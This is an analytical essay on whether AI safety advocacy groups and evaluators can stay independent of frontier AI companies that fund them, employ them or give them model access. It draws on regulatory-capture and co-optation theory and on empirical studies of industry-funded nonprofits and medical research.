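# How funding ties to industry shape the independence of AI safety advocacy

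## What would it mean for an AI safety group to be independent of the AI industry?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. The harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that people can no longer control, and many in the field regard human extinction as a real possibility. Much of what AI safety groups want to change happens inside a handful of frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build the most capable models. Many of the groups also have ties to those companies through money, jobs, friendships or access to models. "Conflicted", "captured" and "not independent" are three different accusations that each need different evidence, though critics of such ties tend to use them interchangeably.

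*Map of AI Safety v2*, an online directory of the field, sorts its organisations into 16 categories. Four roles are enough here:

- **Advocacy** groups try to change laws, company conduct or public opinion. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the top AI companies were among its signers.
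- **Evaluators** test companies' models or review their safety claims. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, assesses models before their release and has published its own reports on them, separately from the developers.
- **Research** groups study how to make AI systems safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, was one of the first.
- **Grantmakers** decide which of the others can pay their staff. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023.

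An advocacy group can criticise a company without its cooperation, but an evaluator needs access to the company's models. In practice the roles overlap considerably. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, incubated an auditing organisation. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written during an attempt to map the whole field, describes the same names appearing at several organisations, often because funders had taken leadership or advisory posts in groups they funded.

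### Independence, conflict of interest and capture

An AI safety group is independent if it is free to reach and publish conclusions that harm a funder, employer or ally without serious consequences for itself. This depends on the group's situation, so a clean record does not establish it. For example, an evaluator might test one company's models under an agreement the company can end at any time. Its first five reports might accurately say that the models passed, and nobody might have pressured it. The evaluator is still not independent if a damaging sixth report would end its access.

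Evaluators need more than the freedom to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep going. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects it studied, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, since a team that cannot run its own tests fails one of the conditions, but it does identify a common arrangement that looks independent from outside.

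A conflict of interest is a secondary interest that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. The standard account comes from medicine. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 committee defined a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as producing an honest test result. The secondary interest might be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. For example, a researcher whose husband works at a frontier AI company has a conflict of interest when reviewing that company's safety report, even if the review is harshly critical and shows no bias.

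An overseer is captured when it regularly serves the interests of those it oversees, which can happen without money changing hands. For example, a group that reviews an AI company might be funded by a foundation with no stake in AI. But if its staff went to university with the company's engineers, see them at weekends and want their respect, they might accept explanations from the company, year after year, that they would reject from a stranger. This is called cultural capture, and it would not appear in a record of the group's payments.

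The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more narrowly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), as regulation that industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Under their definition, the weekend friendships count only if the company cultivated them for that purpose. The wider definition drops intent because people who rely on a review are badly served either way. This makes it easier to allege capture carelessly, so the demand for evidence has to stay high. Their distinction between strong and weak capture is also useful. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. Under weak capture, the public gets less than it should but still benefits; an evaluator that softens some of its criticism, for example, may still catch a dangerous model. Carpenter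 and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

### The kinds of tie

| Tie | What criticism of the company could cost | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct company grant | Renewal of the grant | Yes |
| Donations from company employees or founders | The donors' goodwill | No, though their wealth may sit in company shares |
| A funder's shares in a company | Some of the funder's wealth, if the criticism leads to costly rules | No |
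| Past or hoped-for jobs | Former colleagues' regard, or a future offer | Partly |
| Friendship and marriage | Harmony at home or among friends | No, except where a spouse's job is at stake |
| Access to models | The ability to do the work at all | Yes |

Public argument concentrates on money. The medical committee did too, because financial interests are easier to count and regulate than the others, though it did not think they were necessarily more corrupting. It also noted research suggesting that small gifts can sway people's decisions, perhaps without their knowing it. So even a small grant may influence a group, and a group that takes no company money has addressed only some of the interests on the list.

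Outsiders are most likely to miss a safety group's dependence on AI companies for access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluators usually get access because a company invites or hires them. Payment creates a conflict of interest that an unpaid invitation avoids, but the company controls the terms in both cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could be required to disclose professional and personal conflicts as well as financial ones, as financial auditors are.

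If a safety group's funder owns shares in an AI company, those shares can pull the group toward regulation or away from it. A law that slowed all frontier development might cost the funder a great deal, but a law that burdened the company's rivals more than the company itself could make the funder richer. The funder has little to fear from a single critical report, which will hardly affect the value of a large company.

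### Would the group have said something else?

Suppose an advocacy group accepts money from a company and later publishes a mild statement about that company. The right way to test whether the tie changed what the group said is to ask whether it would have said something else without the tie. This counterfactual test is very hard to carry out. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese explains that anyone can observe lobbying, but influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done otherwise, and nobody can observe what they would have done.

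Investigators can't observe what a group would have said without industry money, so they rely on indirect evidence. They can compare the group's positions before and after the funding, but AI models and the evidence about them have changed in the meantime, and a company may choose to give when a group is already softening its positions. They can also compare the group with similar groups that took no industry money, but companies choose whom to fund, so the funded groups probably differed from the start. Internal documents are better evidence. A draft with a paragraph deleted after a funder's phone call comes close to direct proof, but such drafts seldom become public, and they don't show what a cautious author left out from the start.

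Asking the people involved is not much more informative. The National Academies committee pointed out that professional work consists of many small judgements whose motives are rarely clear, and that a serious attempt to uncover those motives would be slow and intrusive. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore deal with people's circumstances rather than their motives.

Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which the AI safety community could not settle despite its unusual fondness for counterfactual reasoning. Critics held that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the sum elsewhere, or a little later, and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's attention to safety. The dispute concerns the effect of funding on the technology rather than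 on public statements, but judging either effect requires knowing what would have happened without the funding.

Carpenter and Moss try to spell out what someone who alleges capture should have to prove. The accuser should say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now-defunct airline regulator, comes closest among American cases to meeting this standard, but even there they see reason to question the evidence. They accept that so high a standard will miss some real capture. It seems right for accusing a particular group, but it is far too high for deciding whether to take precautions, which a conflict of interest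 is enough to justify.

### How a field can move when no group does

The counterfactual test detects only an influence effect, where a tie changes what an organisation says. Money can also change the field through a selection effect, where funders back organisations that already agree with them. The test misses this effect because no organisation changes what it says.

Take ten imaginary safety groups with ten staff each. Score each group from 1 to 10 by how strict a law it wants, where the group at 1 would settle for voluntary promises, the group at 10 wants a ban on stronger models, and the rest occupy the steps between. The average position is 5.5. Now a funder arrives who prefers mild rules. The funder gives money to the groups at 1, 2, 3 and 4, attaches no conditions and never calls. Each of the four hires twenty more people. Weighted by staff, the field's average position becomes

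$$\frac{30 \times (1+2+3+4) + 10 \times (5+6+7+8+9+10)}{180} = \frac{750}{180} \approx 4.2$$

If the groups at 9 and 10 then run out of money and close, the average drops to 3.5, even though nobody has changed their mind. None of the ten groups would have said anything different without the funder, but a minister or journalist who listens to the field as a whole would have heard something different.

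An influence effect could produce the same first drop, from 5.5 to 4.2, if all ten groups stayed the same size and each softened its position by 1.3 points. The listener could not tell the two cases apart, but they need different remedies. A rule that bars donors from reading drafts might prevent the softening but would not affect the hiring. Selection can also move the average in either direction. If the funder had backed the groups at 7, 8, 9 and 10, the average would have risen to 6.8, so a company that wanted regulation could make the field sound stricter without persuading anyone.

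Something like this has happened in medicine. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes the case of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to judge these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed, published prolifically and chaired a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should assess such drugs. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death, and they are estimated to have killed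 tens of thousands of people or more. Many industry-funded researchers held leading roles in that trial, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had corrupted them.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that selection alone could do this, without unconscious bias. Twenty simulated researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. Each researcher's methods have a slant, so some honestly measure the worse treatment as the better one. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor the worse treatment, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from whoever runs the most trials. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. The effect vanished when all the researchers used the same methods, because the company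 had nobody to select.

The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but not how large its effect is in any real field. It assumes that the company knows each researcher's slant in advance, which is generous for drug trials but quite realistic for advocacy, where groups publish their positions. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies can shape research on their own products in this way, and that they can select for topics as well as conclusions. For example, Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or facilitated work on nudging users away from bad content, which directs attention to users rather than to the design of the platforms.

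### Why agreement with a company proves little

A safety group and Anthropic can end up backing the same bill in several ways. The company may have influenced the group, which is an easy accusation for critics to make. The group may instead have persuaded the company, which is what advocacy groups are for, or both may have learned their views from the same people.

In AI, a lot of history supports the last explanation. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team for a time. Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, and Amodei left to start Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Given this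 shared history, one would expect considerable agreement between Anthropic and the groups that watch it even if no money had ever passed between them.

Timing is more informative. If a company abandons a commitment and a group that used to demand it stops doing so a month later, their shared past does not explain the change, though new evidence might if it reached both of them. Shared origins do not rule out industry influence either, because cultural capture works through old friendships and a common sense of who counts as serious.

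Ties to the industry have not guaranteed agreement with it either. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, some prominent safety researchers had openly broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". But neither agreement nor criticism shows whether a group is independent. A group can agree with a company without being captured by it, and a group that depends on one company can attack that company's rivals without hurting itself.

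## How does co-optation theory explain the taming of a movement?

An institution co-opts its critics when it reduces the threat they pose by absorbing them through seats, money or recognition. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that Congress set up in 1933 to bring dams and electricity to the rural South. Many southern farm organisations distrusted large federal projects, partly because they wanted to protect racial segregation. According to Markus Holdo's *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* (2024), the government brought these organisations into the planning and presented the project as grassroots democracy. The people most likely to lead local resistance came to see the project as their own.

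Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an institution gives outsiders a visible role to win public consent but keeps the decisions for itself. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to people who are strong enough to cause trouble, usually without publicity. A frontier AI company that appoints a famous critic to an advisory board with no powers is using the formal kind. It is using the informal kind if it quietly lets a well-connected safety group rewrite its testing policy so that the group won't lobby for a law.

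The Tennessee Valley Authority gave local farmers' associations visible roles, but it gave real power to the established farm interests, the state agricultural colleges and the American Farm Bureau Federation. The agency handed much of its farm programme to the colleges, whose allies inside the agency then fought public ownership of the land around the reservoirs and opposed other New Deal agencies that served poorer farmers. The Authority had averted a threat by giving up part of its own programme. So if a safety group takes a seat at an AI company, the group might become tamer, the company might become more cautious, or both. Historians still disagree about how much of the Authority's case co-optation explains. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the Authority's early years, stresses New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination".

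### Acceptance without results

William Gamson used the word more narrowly in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He took 53 American groups, including trade unions, that had challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945, and asked two questions about each. Did its opponents come to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for its constituency? And did the people it spoke for win new advantages? The answers give four outcomes:

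| | Won new advantages | Won none |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5) |
| **Opponents did not accept it** | Pre-emption (6) | Collapse (22) |

Four hypothetical safety groups, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each want a different AI company to let outsiders test its models before release. Alder gets a full response, because its company negotiates with it and agrees to the tests. Birch's company invites it to quarterly meetings and thanks it in public but keeps releasing untested models, so Birch has been co-opted in Gamson's sense. Cedar's company refuses to answer its letters but brings in outside testers anyway, which is pre-emption. Dogwood gets neither meetings nor tests, and collapses.

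Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 (80%) also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 groups (21%) that did not win acceptance. This is evidence against treating acceptance in itself as a warning sign. But it doesn't show that acceptance helps, because opponents may accept groups that are already beating them.

Gamson's category also describes a result without its cause. Birch might have bargained as hard as anyone could and still lost. Selznick's farm interests would not count as co-opted in Gamson's table, because they won a great deal. A critic who calls a safety group "co-opted" could therefore mean that it got nothing from the company or, nearly the opposite, that it got a lot.

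### How a group becomes tamer

Robert Michels thought that organisations could tame themselves. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, and asked why small groups of officials ran parties committed to equality. He argued that a large organisation needs full-time staff, who become hard to replace because they acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack. These officials depend on the organisation for their pay and standing, so they gradually start to treat its survival as the goal and avoid fights that could destroy it. Michels called this tendency toward rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

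Co-optation can work without an outsider offering anyone a bribe. Three volunteers lose nothing by demanding that an AI company shut down, but a director with sixty employees and eight months of money in the bank has to consider how the same demand would affect the next grant. The director may honestly conclude, perhaps correctly, that the group does more good by surviving.

The "iron law" is too strong. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on social movements, summarises several studies that bear on it. Elisabeth Clemens found that the American women's movement used many kinds of organisation and invented new ones as circumstances changed. Suzanne Staggenborg, who followed pro-choice groups over time, found that professional staff moved groups toward more conventional tactics but also kept them going when conditions were bad. In *Poor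 People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win benefits through disruption and that building organisations blunts it. According to the slides, the overall conclusion after a large debate in the 1980s was that the taming effect exists but organisations sometimes help groups win.

Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen (2005) added the outside institution to the story, and broke the process into stages. Their case was community mediation in the United States, where volunteers settled neighbourhood disputes as an alternative to the courts. Roughly, the process runs as follows:

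1. A movement becomes troublesome or useful enough that the authorities engage with it.
2. The authorities adopt its language and techniques, and invite its people to take part.
3. Taking part changes the leaders' work and then the programme's goals.
4. Rules, funding and standards fix the milder version in place.

Mediation centres were supposed to be an alternative to the courts, but they came to depend on the courts for cases and money.

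In AI, the stages might start with campaigners demanding "independent testing", meaning tests by people the company neither chooses nor pays. Companies then use the phrase for tests by contractors they hire. Some campaigners go to work for the contractors, and an industry standard defines independent testing as the kind of testing the contractors do. Anyone who repeats the original demand now seems to be asking for something the companies have already granted.

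Almost any story can fit a stage model in hindsight, and many movements are winning when the authorities borrow their language. It is therefore useful to check, between the second and third stages, whether a company that has taken over a movement's words has also changed the practice they described.

Movements can put different kinds of pressure on companies than on courts and governments. Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) examines co-optation by corporations, and its central problem is that a group can gain access but lose leverage. Suppose a safety group's campaign embarrasses an AI company just before it sells shares to the public. The company offers monthly meetings with its engineers and asks for nothing in return. The group learns a lot and gets some small changes made, but it lets the campaign lapse because campaigning would sour the meetings. Over two years, its volunteers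 drift away and its press contacts move on. The company can then cancel the meetings with little risk, because the group can no longer run the kind of campaign that prompted the offer.

In this example, nobody at the group has to change their mind about AI, and each decision to hold off for another month may be sensible. But the access stays valuable only while the group could go back to campaigning, so a group that wants to keep its leverage probably has to spend money on maintaining its ability to campaign, even if it hopes not to use it.

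### Money that steers a movement

Funders can moderate a movement without converting any group in it. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) looked for this effect in the American civil rights movement by combining newspaper reports of protests with records of funding. They found that outside money followed mobilisation. Donors favoured the more moderate organisations, especially from the mid-1960s on, and funding fell after 1973, once the disruption had declined. Jenkins and Eckert used the term "channelling" for the way this money steered the movement toward moderate, professional work.

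They also found evidence against the simpler explanation that rich donors buy off radicals. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides, some donors knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them. The funding also did not seem to distract the movement from the more militant "Black power" agenda. Channelling seems to be mostly a selection effect, although a group that hopes for a grant may also soften its programme to qualify.

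*The Price of Civil Rights* describes how a funder may have changed the work of the NAACP, the oldest of the large civil rights organisations. The NAACP had campaigned against racial violence, but after 1930 it turned to fighting segregated education. Histories of the movement describe the education campaign at length without explaining why the organisation chose it. The paper looks for an explanation in the actions of the NAACP's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, and calls this kind of influence "movement capture".

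The Fund was a left-wing foundation that sympathised with the cause, so a funder can redirect a movement without opposing it. The education campaign led to a major legal victory, *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools, but campaigners lost years of work against lynching, which they had considered more urgent. A better complaint than that the movement was "tamed" is that its funders had too much say in what it worked on. That complaint could be fair even if the Fund chose well.

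### Capture through identity, status and relationships

Everything so far has involved a benefit that an institution or donor can give or withhold. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor James Kwak (2014), examines why American bank regulators had so often sided with banks in the previous two decades, when material self-interest seemed an incomplete explanation. In one of his examples, a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest", which meant that only the law of South Dakota would apply. Citibank had put its card business there because the state's rules were favourable. Twenty-five states sided with the cardholder, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator.

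According to ProMarket, Kwak proposed three ways such sympathy could arise without payment. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people "whom they perceive as being in their in-group", from people of higher social or intellectual status, or from people they know socially. All three could easily apply to someone who reviews an AI company's safety claims and comes from the same AI safety community as the company's staff.

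None of this proves that the reviewer's conclusions are wrong. Kwak concedes that it is hard to show that financial deregulation went against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time. Even in the Citibank case, one can argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules made credit cheaper. He also wrote in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", where regulators act on their own views about the world.

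This is a serious problem for AI safety, because the groups and the companies often share views as a result of their shared history. But Kwak's mechanisms, unlike ideology, predict that the same argument should persuade people more when it comes from a friend or someone they admire. An experimenter could give safety reviewers the same test results and the same excuses for a failed test, and tell half of them that the material came from a company they respect and half that it came from one they don't. If both halves were equally forgiving, that would count against cultural capture. A difference would be harder to interpret, because a company's record can be a good reason to trust it. The experiment would work best with claims that reviewers could check for themselves.

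### Why moderates may need radicals

Not every group in a movement needs to stay as far from its opponents as possible. Herbert Haines studied how radicals' actions affect moderates, which he called radical flank effects. These effects can be negative, if radicals cause a backlash that hurts everyone in the movement, or positive, if they make moderates look like people opponents can work with.

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988), Haines measured the effect mainly by the outside income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He ranked them from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, and that the whole movement's income rose dramatically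 during the 1960s. After 1965, outside income generally fell for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups. Haines concluded that militancy had helped the moderates raise money. He argued that it also won them concessions, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met old demands of the moderate groups at a time when many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual methods.

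The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. Morgan points out that 46% of the income data is estimated or missing. The seven organisations do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is important to the argument. Donations might also have risen because Americans saw television footage of police attacking peaceful marchers, which would have helped moderates with or without a radical flank.

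Haines counts more outside money as help for the moderates, whereas Jenkins and Eckert describe the same sort of money, going to the same sort of groups, as the means by which donors steered the movement. Both could be true, since a moderate group might win more because of the radicals and also become more cautious as it grows. Income figures can't show which effect was larger without evidence of what the groups demanded and what they won.

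If the positive effect is real, a movement can benefit from having both kinds of group. One safety group might campaign for a ban on more powerful AI while another negotiates with companies over testing, offering them an easier settlement than a ban. The negotiators would have less to offer if the campaigners disappeared. A funder who pays only for moderate work could therefore weaken the moderates too, without the damage showing in their accounts.

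### When an institution prefers critics it does not control

Holdo argues that a government or company may want legitimacy from its critics, and that theorists overlook this when they assume, as they often do, that the powerful would always co-opt their critics if they could. Co-optation seems to have the fewest drawbacks, since suppression can provoke more protest and concessions mean giving something up and looking weak. But approval means little if it comes from someone who could not have withheld it. Holdo and Bengtsson argue in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that co-opted challengers lose their credibility and become politically irrelevant, so an institution that needs outside endorsement should protect its critics' autonomy.

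Holdo's main example is Rosario, in Argentina. After the financial crisis of the early 2000s, with half the country in poverty and protesters in the streets, the city government let residents help decide how to spend part of its budget. *Reasons of Power*, an article on the same case, gives three reasons why officials did not co-opt the participants. A crisis of legitimacy gave them an incentive to try something new. They came to care about the values of the process they had built. And the process could give the government legitimacy only if people saw it as independent. Holdo calls this relationship conditional cooperation, because each side respects the other's interests and can stop cooperating. He gives the same description of the American civil rights movement's dealings with a president who mainly wanted to broaden his electoral base.

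Holdo adds that the little research on the question suggests co-optation is quite rare. Gamson's count of 5 co-opted groups out of 53 fits that claim. But that figure depends on a narrow definition, under which a group that traded its main demand for a minor benefit might not count as co-opted. *Reasons of Power* itself notes that studies of participatory budgeting have often found governments co-opting the participants, so the rate probably varies a lot with the setting.

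Attempts at co-optation can also fail. According to Anderl, Daphi and Deitelhoff, who study how institutions open up to their critics, inclusion often divides a movement and does not always stop it from becoming more radical. Members who stay outside may be angrier than before. A company that confides in one safety group could therefore face a more hostile movement overall.

By Holdo's argument, an AI company has a reason to leave its evaluators alone, since a safety review from a group it obviously controls would reassure nobody. But the company only needs the group to look independent. If the public can't see the contract, a dependent evaluator with a good reputation is more useful to the company than an independent one, because it provides the same reassurance with less risk of a damaging report. The incentive therefore protects evaluators' independence only to the extent that outsiders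 can verify that independence, and the incentive probably weakens when a company has plenty of customers and no crisis of trust.

### What would count against a charge of co-optation?

The word "co-optation" carries a moral accusation. Some scholars object that it invites outsiders to judge activists' authenticity by categories that have little to do with the activists' own experience. These scholars would rather keep morality out of the analysis. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) replies that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms and hold people responsible for it. Guevara Fino proposes the concept of "moral authenticity", the importance that people place on acting like the kind of person they aspire to be.

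This explains well why the accusation hurts, but it doesn't answer the question about oversight. A sincere campaigner might join an AI company's advisory board, keep every ideal, and still leave the company under less pressure, while an ambitious cynic in the same seat might win a binding rule. The test for co-optation is therefore whether the threat to the company fell after the campaigner joined, whatever the campaigner's character.

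Suppose that a safety group joins a company's advisory board in March and stops calling for a pause on larger models in September. Several observations would count against the claim that the company co-opted it:

- Minutes from January show that the group had already decided to drop the demand.
- Similar groups with no ties to any company dropped it in the same months, after new evidence appeared.
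- The group replaced it with a demand that the company resists just as hard.
- The company gave up something substantial that it had previously refused to give, and the group can show that its bargaining was the reason.
- The group publishes a report that damages the company, or leaves the board when the company breaks a promise.

The January minutes would be nearly decisive, unless the group already expected the invitation. The last item is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group can criticise a company over small matters while avoiding the ones that would lose it the seat. It would help to know whether the report concerned something the company badly wanted to keep quiet.

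A charge of channelling needs different evidence because it concerns the whole field. The charge would be weaker if radical groups had grown as fast as moderate ones, or if moderate groups had grown just as fast without the funder's money.

People who accuse a group of being co-opted should also say in advance what they would accept as evidence of its independence. If they take the group's silence as proof that the company bought it, and its criticism as dissent that the company permits for show, nothing the group does could count in its favour.

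## Does industry money measurably change what its recipients say?

People and groups that take industry money make statements that favor the industry more often than others do, sometimes many times more often. Most studies that find this pattern don't show whether the money changed what recipients said or went to people who already agreed. The study that best separates these two explanations finds that recent money does make a difference, but a much smaller one than a raw comparison of recipients with others suggests.

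### Grants and comments on federal rules

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments from companies, charities, research centres, campaign groups and others. A nonprofit's support is worth more to a company if the agency thinks the nonprofit is independent. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether companies' grants are associated with such support. They took 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and collected the grants that the companies' charitable foundations reported on tax forms. They then matched these grants to comments that the companies and about 11,000 nonprofits filed between 2003 and 2016.

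Suppose an oil company funds a wildlife charity in 2009, and both comment on the same drilling rule in 2010. This means little by itself, because companies tend to fund groups that work on related subjects. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself over time. Was this charity more likely to comment on the same rule as this company when it had received a grant in that year or the year before? The answer depends heavily on what the comparison allows for:

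| What the comparison allows for | Extra chance of commenting on the same rule after a recent grant |
|---|---|
| The calendar year | 1.167 percentage points |
| The year, and how active each company and nonprofit is in general | 0.727 points |
| The year, and everything lasting about the particular pair | 0.133 points |
| The pair, and each side's changes in activity from year to year | 0.080 points |

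A randomly chosen company and nonprofit comment on the same rule in only 0.175% of years, since most such pairs have no connection. An extra 0.133 percentage points is therefore a 76% increase, and an extra 0.080 is a 46% increase. Still, for about 10% of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

The association in the third row is nearly nine-tenths smaller than the raw association in the first. We would expect a large drop if companies mostly fund groups that already work on their issues. But the drop isn't an exact measure of that selection. If a company's grants in some years also made a charity friendlier in the years without grants, comparing those years would hide the influence.

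The timing of grants is the best evidence that shared interests alone don't explain the pattern. In the strictest comparison, grants made before a comment were associated with the company and the nonprofit commenting on the same rule, but grants made the year after were not. If a shared interest in drilling had simply brought the company and the charity together around 2010, some of the extra grants should have arrived in 2011. The same result counts against the idea that companies mostly reward nonprofits after they comment.

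### Did the grants change the wording?

Two organisations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared the texts. They used latent semantic analysis, a technique that turns each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, with more weight on unusual words. They measured the similarity of two comments by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 when the comments use similar vocabulary.

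After a recent grant, a pair's comments were 0.061 standard deviations more similar than the same pair's comments at other times. This change is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would move a pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate is also uncertain because its standard error is 0.035, which means chance alone would produce a difference this large between 5% and 10% of the time.

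Similar vocabulary might also conceal opposite positions, since both sides of an argument about methane will use the word "methane". Bertrand and colleagues checked for this by scoring how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words designed for financial documents. They found no sign that funded nonprofits were opposing their donors, but also no sign that a nonprofit's tone moved closer to its donor's after a grant. There is therefore much better evidence that grants bring nonprofits into debates their donors care about than that grants change the positions nonprofits take in those debates.

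Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for why a nonprofit's comments become more similar to a company's after a grant. The nonprofit may change its comments to get or keep the money, which they call "comments for sale". Or the company may find a nonprofit that already agrees with it about an upcoming rule and pay for the staff time to say so, which they call "comments facilitation". They tried to weaken the second explanation by comparing comments to the same agency, from the same industry and the same type of nonprofit. Similarity still rose by 0.032 standard deviations after a grant. For facilitation to explain this, companies would have to time their grants for when a nonprofit agreed with them more than usual.

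It seems quite possible that companies fund nonprofits that already agree with them. Large companies pay specialists in Washington to watch the agencies every day, and those specialists would probably know which nonprofits were likely to be helpful on a particular rule. So the study can't fully separate influence from selection, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. But even if a grant only helps a charity say what it already believes, the agency hears from a charity that would otherwise have stayed silent, and an official who doesn't know about the grant may count its comment as a second, independent opinion.

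In some individual cases, influence is much clearer. Bertrand and colleagues recount *New York Times* reporting on the Florida conference of the NAACP, which had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the utility doubled its donations while pressing regulators to restrict rooftop solar power. The conference filed comments that repeated the company's lobbying materials word for word, and its director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. Journalists report such cases because they are scandalous, so the cases show that donations sometimes buy comments, but not how often. An earlier paper by most of the same economists, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), estimated that 6.3% of large companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated.

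The grants may also have helped the companies with the agencies. When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion was 0.16 standard deviations closer to the company's own comment than it was for other companies. Agencies that usually name commenters were more than twice as likely to name the company. Controlling for lobbying spending barely changed these results. But a company that recruits allies for an important rule may also write a better comment or make more phone calls, and the data would not show that.

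Grants seemed to have less effect on whether research and policy organisations commented, and most AI safety groups are of this kind. The result was marginal at best, so it is only mildly reassuring. The study covers only grants from corporate foundations, because direct company gifts and executives' personal donations are too hard to trace. Data like these would not include a donation from an AI company's founder.

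### Research that companies sponsor

Medical research offers a more direct comparison, because the result of a drug study is good or bad for the company that sells the drug. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It is a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

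Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected findings on side effects.

On most standard checks, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others, and they more often reported proper blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain the gap. A company can get favourable results from well-run trials without any researcher changing a conclusion for money. It can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and it may also just test drugs that are more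 likely to work.

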